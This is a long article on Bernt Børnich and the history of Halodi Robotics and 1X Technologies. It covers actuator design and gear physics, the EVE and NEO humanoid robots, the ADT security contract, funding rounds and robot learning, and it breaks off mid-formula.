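# Bernt Børnich: from Halodi Robotics to 1X Technologies

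## Education, the founding of Halodi and the Revo1 motor

Bernt Øivind Børnich is a Norwegian engineer and the chief executive of 1X Technologies, a California company that makes humanoid robots for the home. He has led it since 2014, when it began in the Norwegian town of Moss as Halodi Robotics. The company's two models both have two arms, but EVE rolls on wheels and NEO walks on legs. An actuator moves each joint. It consists of a motor and the transmission that carries the motor's force to the joint.

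Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot remotely, often through a virtual-reality headset. Autonomy is the robot's ability to do a task with nobody controlling it. A single job can mix the two. In an interview with the engineering software maker Ansys, *Engineering a ‘Soft Collision’ Between Humans and Humanoid Robots* (2022), Børnich described security robots that patrol a building on their own until one finds, say, a bag blocking a door. An operator then takes over, moves the bag and hands control back.

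### Before Halodi

Børnich told the interviewer in Bridges' *1X at 10* that he followed Honda's walking robot ASIMO and the work at Waseda University, and that he left high school hoping to study robotics in Japan. He instead earned a bachelor's degree in robotics and nano-electronics from the University of Oslo.

His first jobs were in software. According to his speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, he built back-end systems for large companies, mostly to store big data sets and predict customer behavior. He then moved to embedded systems, the small computers that run devices from the inside, and worked on consumer electronics and medical equipment. In *1X*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Segal (2025) names one employer, Data Respons, which develops embedded systems for industry. None of this was robotics, but embedded work is decent preparation for it,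 since a robot joint also needs a small computer that reads sensors and adjusts a motor many times a second.

### Who founded the company

Many profiles name Børnich as the only founder, including Science Norway's *This robot will clean your home and do your laundry* and Sifted's *Bernt Bornich*, a conference biography. Segal gives a fuller account, in which Pål Løken wanted to invest in a robotics company and in 2014 approached Børnich, the roboticist Phuong Nguyen and the machinist Jørgen Sundell. The four founded Halodi in Moss that May.

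In the earliest first-hand account, Robohub's *Designing our home service robot from the ground up* (2016), Børnich and Nguyen called Løken the founder and traced the robot to his impatience. As a technical student in 1987, Løken had seen a new generation of industrial robots arrive and had heard that cheap, small ones would soon follow, but almost thirty years later he was still waiting for them. Nash (2019) introduced Børnich as "Co-founder" in a podcast interview, *Halodi Robotics’ EVEr3*. The sole-founder version therefore looks like later shorthand, although Segal is the only source for including Sundell among the four founders.

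Ansys gives a third version, in which Børnich founded the company in 2015 with Stein Erik Maurice, its operations and finance chief. Nordic 9's *Halodi Robotics adds strategic investment from its customers* also gives 2015 but names only Børnich. Halodi's own funding announcement, published by Silicon Valley Robotics as *Halodi Robotics secures $10.1m in funding for humanoid robots*, lists Maurice as chief operating officer but not as a founder, so the Ansys version is the weakest of the three.

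Norwegian company records do not decide the matter. Webagent's *1X TECHNOLOGIES AS*, a listing of register data, gives 1 June 2022 as the founding date of the present Norwegian company. It is a newer legal entity than the Halodi of 2014, so its entry cannot show who set up the original. (The entry does contain one unusual commitment: the company's stated purpose rules out military use of its technology.)

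Who did what is clearer than who counts as a founder. Børnich designed the motors. He told Ansys that this was his key contribution in the early years, and that he still did most of the motor design himself in 2022. Nguyen, the chief science officer, was mainly responsible for the transmissions and for the software that controls the joints in real time, according to Robohub's *Phuong Nguyen*. He had a doctorate in robotics from the University of Ulsan in South Korea and had worked on surgical robots at Oslo University Hospital. RoboHorizon's *1X Co-Founder Debuts Physical Robotics with $4M Seed* (2025) reports that Nguyen was the lead inventor of EVE. Both men can fairly claim credit, since the actuator needed both a new motor and a new transmission. Løken provided the money and, if the 2016 article is right, the idea.

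The idea from the start was a robot for the home. Nordic 9 describes the first aim as a consumer machine that would let elderly and disabled people stay in their own homes longer. Such a robot touches people all day, and the founders concluded that it could not be built with conventional robot arms.

### What gears do to a joint

Electric motors work best at high speed and low torque, or turning force, but a robot's shoulder or elbow needs to move slowly with high torque. Engineers usually solve this with gears. The gear ratio is the number of times the motor turns for each turn of the joint. At 100:1, the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and, ignoring losses, with a hundred times the torque. Robot makers favour harmonic gears, which are compact and have almost no backlash (slack between the teeth). Kollmorgen, a motor maker, says harmonic gears typically have ratios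 of 30:1 to 320:1.

High gearing is a good tradeoff in a factory, as Børnich and Nguyen acknowledged in their Robohub article. It damps each joint and shields it from disturbances, including those from the other joints, so the arm moves exactly as programmed. It causes problems when the arm touches something it was not programmed to handle.

Part of the trouble is friction. Teeth that mesh without slack rub against each other, and a person pushing on the arm has to overcome motor-side friction multiplied by the gear ratio. The other part is inertia, which grows with the square of the ratio. Suppose the joint turns at speed ω and the gear ratio is N. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, then turns at Nω. If the rotor's own inertia is J, its kinetic energy is

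½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

Anyone who pushes on the joint therefore feels the rotor as a body with inertia N²J, called its reflected inertia. At a gear ratio of 100:1, this is 10,000 times the rotor's own inertia, so even a very light rotor makes the arm respond sluggishly to an outside push. A joint is backdrivable if an outside force on it can turn the motor through the transmission. Friction and reflected inertia both limit how backdrivable a joint is.

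The table illustrates the size of the effect with example figures, not Halodi's. The example uses a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and a joint that must deliver 50 N·m, roughly what a shoulder needs to hold seven kilograms at the end of a 0.7-metre arm. The last column converts the reflected inertia to the equivalent mass at the hand.

| Gear ratio and rotor | Rotor inertia (kg·m²) | Reflected inertia (kg·m²) | Motor torque needed (N·m) | Equivalent mass at the hand |
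|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 kg |
| 5:1, same rotor | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 10 | 5 g |
| 5:1, stronger motor | 0.002 | 0.05 | 10 | 100 g |

The middle row is too optimistic. Lowering the ratio from 100 to 5 cuts the reflected inertia by a factor of 400, but the motor must then produce twenty times the torque, and a stronger motor has a heavier rotor. Two joint motors from the same product range give a rough idea of how much rotor inertia increases with torque. The reseller RCDrone lists the smaller at 0.32 kg with a rotor inertia of 73 g·cm², and the larger at 0.73 kg with 394.8 g·cm². Multiplying each motor's torque constant by its rated current gives about 0.1 N·m for the smaller and 0.48 N·m for the larger. The larger motor therefore has nearly five times the torque and a little over five times the rotor inertia.

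If rotor inertia rises roughly in proportion to torque, a motor with twenty times the torque has twenty times the rotor inertia, as in the bottom row. The reflected inertia then falls by a factor of 20 instead of 400. That is still a large gain, and a motor with more torque for its weight can keep more of it, which is why the plan depended on the motor.

The arm's own weight also affects how hard it hits. EVE's arm weighs 3 kg from the shoulder down, according to Robohub. If we treat it as a uniform rod 0.7 metres long, its inertia at the shoulder is about 0.5 kg·m², regardless of the motor. The rotor in the example adds twice that at 100:1, while the stronger motor adds only a tenth of it at 5:1. When the rotor adds so little, nearly all the energy of a blow at a given speed comes from the arm itself, so a lighter arm hits with less energy. Padding can soften the blow further by spreading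 it over more time and a larger area.

Makers of "collaborative" robots, meant to work beside people, knew about the problem, and Børnich and Nguyen reviewed their remedies. Some measured the outside force with a sensor and had the motor give way. Others put a spring between motor and joint. A third group used gear ratios that were low only by industry standards, often still above 100. The two argued that all of these methods work at low speed, but none can match a human arm for speed and dexterity in contact with the world. With the sensor method, for example, the controller can react only after contact has begun, and until it does, the person is pushing against the full reflected inertia.

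Engineers outside the company have since identified the same problem. *A Cycloidal Quasi-Direct Drive Actuator Design, Fabrication and Control*, an open-source motor project for mid-sized humanoids, uses a 10:1 gear ratio on the grounds that high-ratio gearboxes are unsuitable for safe contact with people.

### The Revo1 drive

Halodi's answer had two parts, the motors and the transmission, and the name Revo1 has been used for both. Nash uses it for the motors, which he says Børnich invented. Segal uses it for the transmission. Halodi itself uses it for the whole drive system, in a description included in a stock-exchange notice from its customer StrongPoint.

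Børnich and Nguyen designed the motor for high torque at low speed. Manufacturers tune most motors for medium or high speed, because a faster motor loses less of its power as heat in the windings. Børnich and Nguyen argued that the efficiency of the motor alone is the wrong measure, since a geared arm loses much of its energy in the gears. Low friction also let their motors act as generators and recover energy whenever the arm braked or lowered something. They reported in Robohub that the arm drew roughly 2 to 15 watts to move in early tests, not counting any recovered energy. But the arm carried nothing in those tests, which makes the design look more efficient than it would be under load. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the torque, and an arm holding a heavy bag in place has no motion from which to recover energy.

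The transmission was a tendon drive, in which motors pull cables to move the joints. Børnich and Nguyen took the idea from haptics, the field that builds devices that let people feel forces by hand. Each link between motor and joint uses a pair of cables tightened against each other, leaving almost no slack in either direction. The team spent a long time on the shape of the drums the cables wrap around. With the right shape, a cable keeps its exact length as the joint turns and never slides along the drum, which allows very high tension with hardly any friction or noise.

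The cables also ran through differentials, which couple two motors to two movements of a joint. The joint makes one movement when the motors turn the same way and the other when they turn opposite ways. If only one movement needs force, both motors can drive it, which according to the company made the robot up to twice as strong. The differentials also let the designers move weight up the arm towards the body, where it adds less to the force of a blow.

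With so little friction, the controller could command torque directly instead of position. It calculates how the arm should move under the torques it applies, and any deviation must come from an outside force, so the whole arm serves as a touch sensor. Børnich and Nguyen wrote that EVE could be pushed along with a finger. One drawback of low gearing is cogging, the slight unevenness in a motor's pull as its magnets pass the iron teeth. Such a joint has little friction or inertia to smooth it out, and Børnich told Nash that Halodi used machine learning to reduce it.

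Børnich has described the result more in terms of energy than force. He told Ansys that a factory robot rushes towards an object, almost stops and then moves again, because touching the object at full speed would break something. People pick up a coffee cup by gently colliding with it. He wanted a robot that could push hard while carrying very little kinetic energy. In Robotics & Automation News' *Halodi Robotics uses Ansys to simulate humanoid robots*, he went further and called for a machine that stays harmless "if everything fails". A light, backdrivable arm meets much of that standard but not all of it, because a joint that yields to a finger will also drop whatever it is holding when the power fails.

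### The company's claims for the motor

In August 2016 Børnich and Nguyen claimed in Robohub a torque-to-weight ratio "almost 4x that of any commercially available motor today". They gave no torque, weight or rival motor for comparison, and did not say whether they meant peak or sustained torque, which can differ severalfold in electric motors. In July 2022 Børnich told Ansys that EVE had about three times the power-to-weight ratio of anything on sale in its size. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2016 one, because power is torque multiplied by speed. A later company text, which survives on the business directory ensun, describes Revo1 as the servo motor with the world's highest torque-to-weight ratio, also without giving a figure.

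No independent measurement of Revo1 appears to be public, so the factor of four is still only the inventors' claim. A high figure is plausible because the principle is sound and others have adopted it.

The safety claim is harder to accept as stated. Silicon Valley Robotics' *Halodi Robotics wins Innovation Award in SVR ‘Good Robot’ Industry Awards* credits the drive with impact energies less than a thousandth of those of comparable systems. In the worked example, the total inertia at the shoulder, including the arm, falls from about 1.5 to 0.55 kg·m², which at equal speed reduces impact energy by a factor of less than three. A thousandfold reduction would require the other robot to be far heavier or faster, and the award notice does not identify it.

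Børnich wanted a robot that was affordable as well as safe and capable, and thought no product had yet been all three. The mechanical parts were mostly aluminium and steel with generous tolerances, so nearly all the cost was in the motors, their electronics and their position sensors. Halodi developed these itself and expected to make them cheaply once volumes were high enough.

Years later, in an interview with Frick in *Tendons, Not Gears*, Børnich still defended the decision to begin with hardware, saying that safe contact is a hardware problem and not an AI problem and "this is why we started with the motors." In the 2016 article, Børnich and Nguyen wrote that the body was capable of almost any feat, so the difficulty now lay in the software. They planned a "cloud-brain" that would remember where things were in a house and how to grasp them, with an app store where outsiders would contribute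 the more complicated tasks. They were looking for investors to help them build it and take EVE from prototype to mass production.

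## EVE, the first customers and the change of name, 2017–2023

Halodi built EVE around the Revo1 drive, with a human-shaped upper body and two arms on a wheeled base. The 2016 prototype had 20 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, seven in each arm, and could carry 10 kg, according to Børnich and Nguyen's design article for Robohub. Segal describes a later version with 25 degrees of freedom, panoramic cameras and two computers: an Intel processor to control the joints in real time and an Nvidia one to run neural networks. It ran for up to four hours on a charge.

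EVE's wheels limited where it could work. EEJournal reasoned that buildings have to admit wheelchairs, and that EVE could go wherever a wheelchair can. Most offices and hospitals have ramps and lifts, but many private homes have neither, so although the company wanted to serve homes, its first robot was better suited to workplaces.

Halodi first showed EVE in public in July 2017, when the robot sorted warehouse products and did simple kitchen jobs. At a second demonstration in January 2019, it drove around a warehouse and sorted packages. Segal describes the 2019 navigation as autonomous but does not say whether the kitchen work was. This matters because a person could also teleoperate EVE, from close by or from miles away, according to a profile of the robot by the security company Kaspersky.

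Some profiles date EVE's release to 2018, perhaps because it appeared that year at IROS, a large robotics conference. Nash (2018) interviewed Børnich about it there in *IROS 2018 Exhibition (Part 1 of 3)*. By May 2019 Børnich was telling Nash about a third version, EVEr3, and how Halodi would support researchers who used it. Nordic 9 reports that Halodi made only three robots in 2020 and was still at the prototype stage, so none of these dates marks a product launch in the usual sense.

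### Looking for buyers

Børnich told Nash in 2018 that an affordable home robot was still his long-term goal, but the company needed other customers first. Research institutions bought some early robots to test them for other uses. Segal also lists paid pilots in care at Sunnaas, a Norwegian rehabilitation hospital, and I-Mens, a Belgian organisation that looks after elderly people.

In 2021 Halodi turned to shops and packaging in its search for customers. It raised 86 million kroner, about $10 million, in a round led by the investment company Valinor. Three customers also invested: the Italian packaging company Altopack, the Norwegian retail technology supplier StrongPoint and ADT Commercial, which sold security services to American businesses. In its announcement, which Silicon Valley Robotics carried, Halodi promised a fourth generation of the robot.

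StrongPoint (2021) valued its partnership with Halodi at about 8 million kroner, half for joint research and half for shares in Halodi. The plan was for a robot to take over repetitive work in grocery stores, such as serving customers collecting online orders. According to AM's Estonian report *Eesti poodidesse tulevad 2023. aastal tööle humanoidrobotid* (2021), StrongPoint expected a prototype by the end of 2021 and hoped for mass production from 2023. Halodi's March 2023 funding announcement does not mention a grocery robot.

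Young hardware companies often have customers who are also shareholders, but their orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers who own no shares. For StrongPoint, 4 million kroner in shares was a cheap way to keep its place in the queue for Halodi's robots. Segal puts Halodi's whole order pipeline in 2021 at $3 million, with security the most promising part.

### The ADT agreement

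ADT Commercial made Halodi a strategic partner in April 2021. ADT Commercial was then part of ADT, the largest alarm company in the United States, and wanted exclusivity in return for its investment. Its president, Bresingham, said in Security Systems News' *ADT Commercial introduces humanoid robotics to security industry* that "once we get the robots working," ADT would be the only company able to offer them.

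Guard work looked like a good match for a robot with limited autonomy because much of it consists of walking the same corridors and checking the same doors. EEJournal blamed the high turnover of guards on bad hours, low pay and boredom. EVE needed an operator only when it found something odd, so one operator could in principle cover several robots. ADT still had to persuade its customers. In *Slowly Bot Surely*, Bateman (2022) describes ADT staff using a video call, with an appearance by a six-foot robot named Gemini, to win a customer's commitment to a trial.

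On 22 March 2022 Halodi Robotics (2022) announced an agreement to provide ADT Commercial with 140 humanoid robots. Børnich called it, to the company's knowledge, "the single biggest contract ever for humanoid robots". The company originally included a sentence about pilots under way and availability to customers in late 2022, but removed it in a corrected version. It still promised that an operator could use the robot to pick up "objects or even people", which is hard to believe because the prototype had a payload of 10 kg.

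Segal gives the economics as the company reported them. Each robot cost about 1 million kroner ($100,000) to build, and ADT was to rent it for about 500,000 kroner a year. For the whole fleet that makes

140 × 500,000 = 70 million kroner a year in rent

140 × 1,000,000 = 140 million kroner to build

Two years' rent would therefore have covered only construction, not repairs, software, remote operators or interest. Halodi would also have had to pay for the robots before the rent came in, and 140 million kroner was well over the 86 million it had raised in 2021. Nordic 9 reports that the company was aiming that year for a production cost of under $20,000 a robot, which about five months' rent would have covered.

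The annual rent of 500,000 kroner would have cost ADT less than $6 an hour if the robot could patrol around the clock. The actual cost per hour of patrol was higher, because the robot had to recharge after four hours and the operator's wages were extra.

### How many robots ADT received

No public count of deliveries appears to exist, and the evidence suggests far fewer than 140. In January 2023, ten months after the agreement, ADT (2023) announced EvoGuard, a new brand for its security robots and drones, and said the humanoid was still in development, with a market launch planned for that year. Later in 2023, 1X's *Announcing rebranding* (2023) claimed that the company had deployed EVE "at scale" in the United States. It gives 140 only as a goal for manufacturing capacity, shared between Norway and Dallas.

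The accounts allow a rough upper estimate of how many robots ADT rented. 21st.ai's company listing, *1X TECHNOLOGIES AS*, puts the Norwegian company's total operating income at 14.5 million kroner in 2022 and 11.6 million in 2023, and Webagent gives revenue of 15.2 million for 2024. If all of this had been rent from ADT at the reported rate, it would have paid for 29 robots in 2022, 23 in 2023 and 30 in 2024. Some of the income presumably came from other customers, which would lower the estimate. The estimate could also be too low, because the company was only registered in July 2022, so its first accounts may cover part of a year, and an American subsidiary could have collected some of the rent. Still, 140 robots would require a large amount of income that does not appear in these figures.

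Some sources nevertheless treat the contract as money earned. Robotics Press' *1X Technologies* gives 70 million kroner as revenue for 2022 and calls it the only audited figure available. That is almost five times the income in the Norwegian accounts, and ADT would have had to pay a full year's rent on 140 robots in 2022, when the product was not yet on the market.

ADT sold its commercial arm for $1.6 billion in August 2023, according to *ADT Overview* by IPVM, which covers the security trade. The new owners renamed it Everon, and the partnership continued. 1X describes Everon as an investor and reseller that used EVE under the name Apollo. 1X's EVE page mentions fleets at corporate campuses that Everon guards, where the robots open doors, take lifts and use keypads alongside human operators, but gives no number. IPVM's *The Failure of Security Robotics 1.0 Analyzed* noted that a boom in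 robotics had not reached physical security.

### Learning from recorded teleoperation

In the ADT announcement, Halodi described EVE as performing "pre-programmed services" with the help of AI. Pre-programming works for a patrol route, but an engineer has to do more work for every new door handle or piece of clutter. The month after the announcement, Børnich hired Eric Jang as vice president of AI. From 2018 to 2021, Jang had worked at Google on BC-Z, a project that trained robot arms by imitation rather than pre-programming them.

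Imitation learning starts with a person doing the task through the robot. An operator opens a door, say, while the robot records what its cameras see and which movements the operator commands. Call the camera image o, the instruction ("open the door") c and the commanded movement a. A neural network f with adjustable weights θ takes the image and instruction and outputs a movement. Training changes the weights to make the network's movements match the operator's as closely as possible, for example by minimising the average squared error over all N recorded moments:

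L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Teleoperation recorded ten times a second gives 36,000 examples an hour, but most are nearly identical to the ones just before and after them. The network therefore learns more from recordings of a hundred different doors than from a hundred hours of recordings at one door.

The main weakness is that errors accumulate. If the network moves the hand slightly off course, the next image shows a situation that no operator got into. The network has no example to follow, so its next movement is likely to be worse. To counter this, BC-Z had a person watch the robot, take over when it started to fail and add the correction to the training data. Its network also predicted several movements ahead, and the robot carried out only some of them before looking again. Jang counts both techniques among the standard ingredients of later robot models in a farewell post,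 *Leaving 1X* (2026).

Halodi's security business suited this method well. Whenever an operator took over from a patrolling EVE, the robot could record the kind of correction the network needed, while a customer paid for the patrol. The motors may also have helped, because an arm that yields on contact gives a network some room for error, whereas a stiff arm might break the object. Jang admired Børnich's attention to human anatomy, including the way people can grasp things without planning precisely.

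Jang explained in the blog post *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2022) that he had considered large technology companies, OpenAI, Tesla and starting his own company. He chose Halodi because he thought its hardware was about five years ahead of everyone else's. A human-shaped robot could go wherever people go and collect data there, which he expected to be valuable if text and images from the internet turned out not to be enough. His timetable was one year to create value for customers with deep learning, five years to solve manipulation and twenty to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person.

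The bet depended on having many robots, and Halodi had few. The company was also small, with about 40 people in Norway and two in Texas by Jang's count. He remembers being its only employee in California, although it had listed an Oakland office the year before, and he and his first hire worked out of his garage for several months. In his 2022 post, he wrote that robot companies often fail, and that those that set out to build a general-purpose machine tend to narrow it to one dull job when investors get impatient. Halodi, with 140 security robots on order, could easily have narrowed its own robot to security work.

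### A new name and OpenAI's money

Nguyen left in February 2023 and founded Physical Robotics that August. Segal gives no reason for the departure. The company lost one of the two engineers behind its original drive just as it was counting more on learned behaviour.

Halodi announced its new name on 6 March 2023. The dated announcement survives on the hobbyist forum Robots Around the House, in *Neo’s unique gearless design*, and a Silicon Canals news report confirmed the month shortly afterwards. The version on the company's own site is dated 3 July 2023, which is probably when it was posted there. Profiles that put the change in 2022 may have relied on the company register, where the present Norwegian company dates from June of that year. ADT still used the name "Halodi Robotics" in January 2023, so the March date is more reliable.

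Børnich gave two reasons for the name "1X", pronounced "one-ex". The first was that the company's androids, its word for humanoid robots, would eventually work among people "one by one". The second was speed. Robot videos are often sped up to hide how slowly the machine moves, and "1x" is the usual label for footage at normal speed. Børnich said that other androids had to slow down to be functional while his worked at full speed, much the same claim he had made for the motors in 2016. *OpenAI backs Norwegian bipedal robot startup in $23m round*, by Flaherty, includes a company statement in which 1X added that the name better reflected its vision "to augment labour using androids".

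On 23 March, 1X (2023) announced a $23.5 million funding round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund, with Tiger Global and several Norwegian investors also taking part. The announcement gave no valuation. The Decoder's *1x Robotics raises $100 million to launch general-purpose robot* dates the partnership with OpenAI to 2022, so the two companies may have been working together before the investment.

The money was for a two-legged robot, NEO, and for making more EVEs in Norway and North America. Børnich linked the two through learning, saying that androids working among people "need to experience our world". In his view, EVE's deployments had shown the company problems that other roboticists had yet to address. Segal treats the round as the point where 1X turned from commercial pilots to robots for the home, but in its announcement 1X discussed labour shortages and commercial scale and did not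 say that NEO would be a household robot.

1X lost 70 million kroner in 2022 and 129 million in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the new funding of $23.5 million, or roughly 240 million kroner, would cover less than two years of losses.

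## NEO, new investors and the move to California, 2024–2025

In January 2024, 1X announced its second major round of venture funding, a $100 million Series B led by EQT Ventures, part of the Swedish investment group EQT. According to Tech.eu's *1X to scale android production following $100M funding round* (2024), 1X would keep supporting EVE but spend most of the money on NEO. NEO was now a consumer robot for household chores, whereas ten months earlier the company had not said where the robot would work.

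Part of the deal was a secondary transaction, in which investors buy shares from existing holders rather than from the company. It let employees turn stock options into cash, and Børnich called it the first payout 1X had been able to offer its team. The participants were Samsung NEXT, the Norwegian firms Sandwater and Skagerak Capital, and the Nistad group. Tech.eu lists the Nistad group as a new investor, while ArcticStartup's *1x raises 100m series b* lists it as an existing one.

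It is unclear how much of the $100 million reached 1X. *1X Technologies Closes $100 Million Series B* (2024), from the company's law firm, Goodwin, calls the share sale "significant" but gives no amount. EQT's *Norwegian Robotics Startup 1X Secures $100M in Series B Funding* says Sandwater was the third-largest contributor to the round and increased its stake through the secondary transaction. That suggests the $100 million included purchases of existing shares, in which case 1X received less than the full amount.

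The round was large for 1X. It came to 1.07 billion kroner by EQT's conversion, about eight times the company's loss in 2023. The money would not last eight years, however, because 1X was growing. It went from about 40 people in 2022 to around 200 by April 2025, Metz reported in the New York Times article *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*.

(Tech.eu also credits 1X with 250 robots working as night guards. That is far more than the 140 in the ADT agreement, and the income in the Norwegian accounts makes it very hard to believe.)

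### From Beta to Gamma

When Metz first visited 1X's Californian lab, around spring 2024, the engineers had built NEO, but it could not yet walk. They trained a digital copy of the robot to stand, balance and step in simulation, then transferred what it had learned to the real machine. About six months later, Metz pushed a NEO in the chest and it stayed on its feet.

1X unveiled the prototype, NEO Beta, on 30 August 2024 (1X, 2024). It could carry 20 kg and run for two to four hours on a charge, according to Notebookcheck's *1X Technologies announces its Neo bipedal humanoid is one step closer* (2024). 1X planned to put a few in selected homes that year for research. Børnich expected deliveries to households to begin between 2027 and 2030, according to heise online's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*. In November 2024, a teleoperated Beta helped the chef Nick DiGiovanni cook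 a steak dinner in a YouTube video that Segal credits with more than 40 million views.

The next version, NEO Gamma, followed on 21 February 2025. It walked with a human gait, squatted to pick things up and sat in chairs. 1X's *Introducing NEO Gamma* (2025) claims that hardware reliability improved tenfold, without giving a baseline, and that noise fell by 10 decibels, to about the level of a refrigerator. The company wrote that Gamma's design "opens the door to start internal home testing", which suggests that the home trials planned for 2024 had been very small, although Segal reports that a few early users had tried Beta.

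1X scaled back its plans for testing NEO in homes during 2025. In March, Børnich spoke of testing it in "a few hundred to a few thousand" households by December, according to heise online's *1X wants to test humanoid robots in private households before 2025*. By April, the goal was more than 100 homes. In June, 1X had built roughly 100 NEOs of all versions and was still testing them in employees' homes, according to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025).

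### How NEO limits harm, and where it cannot

NEO weighs about 30 kg and stands under five and a half feet tall. Its low weight limits the energy of a collision, but speed matters more because energy grows with the square of speed. A 30 kg robot walking into someone at 4 km/h carries about 19 joules of kinetic energy. It carries nine times as much at 12 km/h, the top running speed heise online gives for Beta.

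Like EVE, NEO has a tendon drive with low reflected inertia, so its arms give way on contact. Soft covers and a knitted nylon suit cushion impacts, and the joints have no gaps that could trap a finger.

The specifications of the later consumer version, reproduced on iFixit, put a number on this: a Head Injury Criterion below 250. Car safety engineers use this measure to estimate how dangerous a blow to the head is. If the head undergoes an average acceleration a, in multiples of gravity, for a time t, in seconds, then

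HIC = t × a^2.5

for whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest value. US crash rules allow up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. The exponent explains why padding helps so much. A blow of 80 g lasting 5 milliseconds scores about 286. If padding halves the acceleration and doubles the time, the score falls to about 101, although the head's change of speed is the same.

A figure below 250 is reassuring if it covers the worst collision NEO can cause, but the specification does not state which part of the robot struck the head, or how fast. An arm is the easy case. With the hand moving at 2 metres a second, an arm like EVE's carries about 2 joules. If NEO topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases

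30 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 235 joules

or more than a hundred times as much. Metz was at Børnich's home when an electrical malfunction made NEO fall over backward onto the kitchen floor, and wondered what such a fall might do to a pet or a child. Backdrivable legs do not help here, because without power they fold under the robot's own weight.

A four-legged robot would be steadier than a humanoid. In All-In's *The $1/Hour Worker* (2026), the interviewer Jason Calacanis asked why humanoid makers did not use four legs, given that a falling robot could break someone's ankle. Peter Fankhauser, who runs the four-legged robot maker ANYbotics, answered that a humanoid may be better in narrow spaces and for work at eye level. Kitchens commonly have narrow spaces and require work at eye level.

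Other hazards have little to do with how hard NEO hits. Dezeen's *Scandi robot servant Neo Gamma is dressed head-to-toe in beige knitwear* includes a picture of the robot pouring tea for two people, and a spill could scald them despite the robot's soft covering. Metz noted that NEO might drop a cup even with a person controlling it. In the TBPN interview, Børnich gave the example of a robot that unloads the dishwasher and leaves the knives in the wrong place in a home with children.

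Software can block risky actions, but this makes a robot somewhat less useful. When a visitor handed Gamma a bag in August 2025, Børnich warned that the load might trip a safety limit and that the robot might stop after a few steps.

### Why Børnich wanted to start in homes

That visit was for an interview, Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep188 humanoid robots home transcript* (2025), in which Børnich argued at length for putting humanoids in homes. Part of his argument was commercial. He said that some specialised machine will beat a humanoid at any single job, so humanoids make sense only in numbers large enough to make them cheap and reliable. He argued that consumer products reach such numbers fastest, citing the iPhone, which passed a billion devices in a little over a decade.

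The deeper reason was that robots learn from variety. Børnich said 1X had seen this with EVE, which stopped improving at a given task after 20 to 40 hours. The low end was for moving a cup back and forth all day, and the high end was for guard work, which involved different doors. He said 1X did not know the equivalent figure for homes, because it had seen no limit at its current scale.

This evidence is useful but weaker than it seems. 1X has not published the learning curves, and a robot can stop improving because it has mastered the job or because its training method can't improve it further. A robot that stops improving on one task could also still learn from a hundred industrial tasks.

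More factory work would do less to teach robots the social behaviour Børnich describes. A robot clearing a table has to judge whether someone has finished with a coffee cup, wants a refill or uses the same cup all day. Børnich said on NVIDIA's podcast that robots that are careful around pets and hold doors for elderly people "have to live and learn among us."

Børnich also wanted data that the internet lacks. A video of someone picking up a cup doesn't record what the person intended or which commands went to the muscles. A robot can record its goal, its action and the result, then try again. Børnich thought internet video and simulation were useful for getting started. He also thought that 10,000 robots recording most of the day would gather more data than the useful, non-duplicated video uploaded to YouTube. At 20 hours each, they would record 200,000 hours a day. YouTube receives about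 720,000 hours a day at the commonly cited rate of 500 hours a minute, so the claim holds if less than about 28% of that is useful and new. That is plausible, but 1X had only about 100 robots.

Børnich made the argument publicly at the TED conference in April 2025. In *Meet NEO, Your Robot Butler in Training* (Børnich, 2025), he compared labour with energy, saying that physical work would become as abundant as light at the flip of a switch, which people once could not imagine. He also showed NEO vacuuming and watering plants. TED called it a live demo but did not specify how much NEO did autonomously.

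### The case for factories

Most of 1X's rivals focused on workplaces instead of homes. Figure had tested humanoids in a BMW factory, and Apptronik was preparing its own for Mercedes-Benz, according to Turner, in *'Jetsons' robot finally arrives*. Agility Robotics began deploying its robot Digit at the logistics company GXO in 2024. These companies argue that a controlled workplace is easier for a robot to navigate. It is also easier to make safe, because an employer can fence off the machine, train everyone near it and keep children out.

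Sacra's *Industrial Revenue Fuels Home Humanoids*, an analysis of an interview with the head of the robot maker Foundation, argues that a company can also earn money from factories while it develops a better robot for the home. In its account, industrial customers already buy robots to fill expensive gaps in their workforce, and each shift produces data on movements, failures and recoveries that could later make a home robot safer.

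Børnich replied that repetitive work does not lead to general intelligence, however well it pays. 1X had also tried industrial work with EVE, but this had not produced a large business or, by Børnich's account, data that stayed useful for long. His argument applies better to a robot that does one job in one plant than to a company with robots in fifty different warehouses. It also does not solve the problem of income, since a household has to pay for a robot that is still learning its chores.

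Homes are also a difficult place for a robot to learn by trial and error. In the TBPN interview, Børnich described a plan to deploy robots that might succeed at a task only half the time and improve them with feedback from their successes and failures. He also said that a home could not tolerate errors at the rate people accept from software. These statements are compatible if the robot practises on safe tasks, such as picking up socks, and avoids dangerous ones, such as handling knives, or if a person supervises it. During Metz's visit to Børnich's house, NEO walked through the rooms on its own, but a technician in the basement guided its hands and supplied its voice.

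### Redwood

On 10 June 2025, 1X introduced Redwood, a model meant to take over much of that technician's work. It has 160 million parameters, or adjustable weights, far fewer than language models with billions. It is small enough to run on the robot's own processor, about five times a second.

1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a model that controls NEO using camera images, the positions of its joints and the forces on them, and a numerical representation of the instruction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, combines these inputs. A diffusion policy then generates movement commands by refining random numbers step by step. The commands cover walking and pelvis position as well as the arms and hands, so NEO can lean into a heavy door as it pushes.

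Redwood updates five times a second, which is slow for keeping a robot upright. Gamma's separate balance controller updates 100 times a second.

1X trained Redwood on recordings from both EVE and NEO, including some from its offices and employees' homes. Besides movements, the model learned to predict where NEO's hands and the relevant objects were in the image. 1X said that this helped it cope with unfamiliar rooms, and that Redwood learned from failures as well as successes. The second claim needs some care. In simplified form, the training minimised

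L = L_location + s × L_movement

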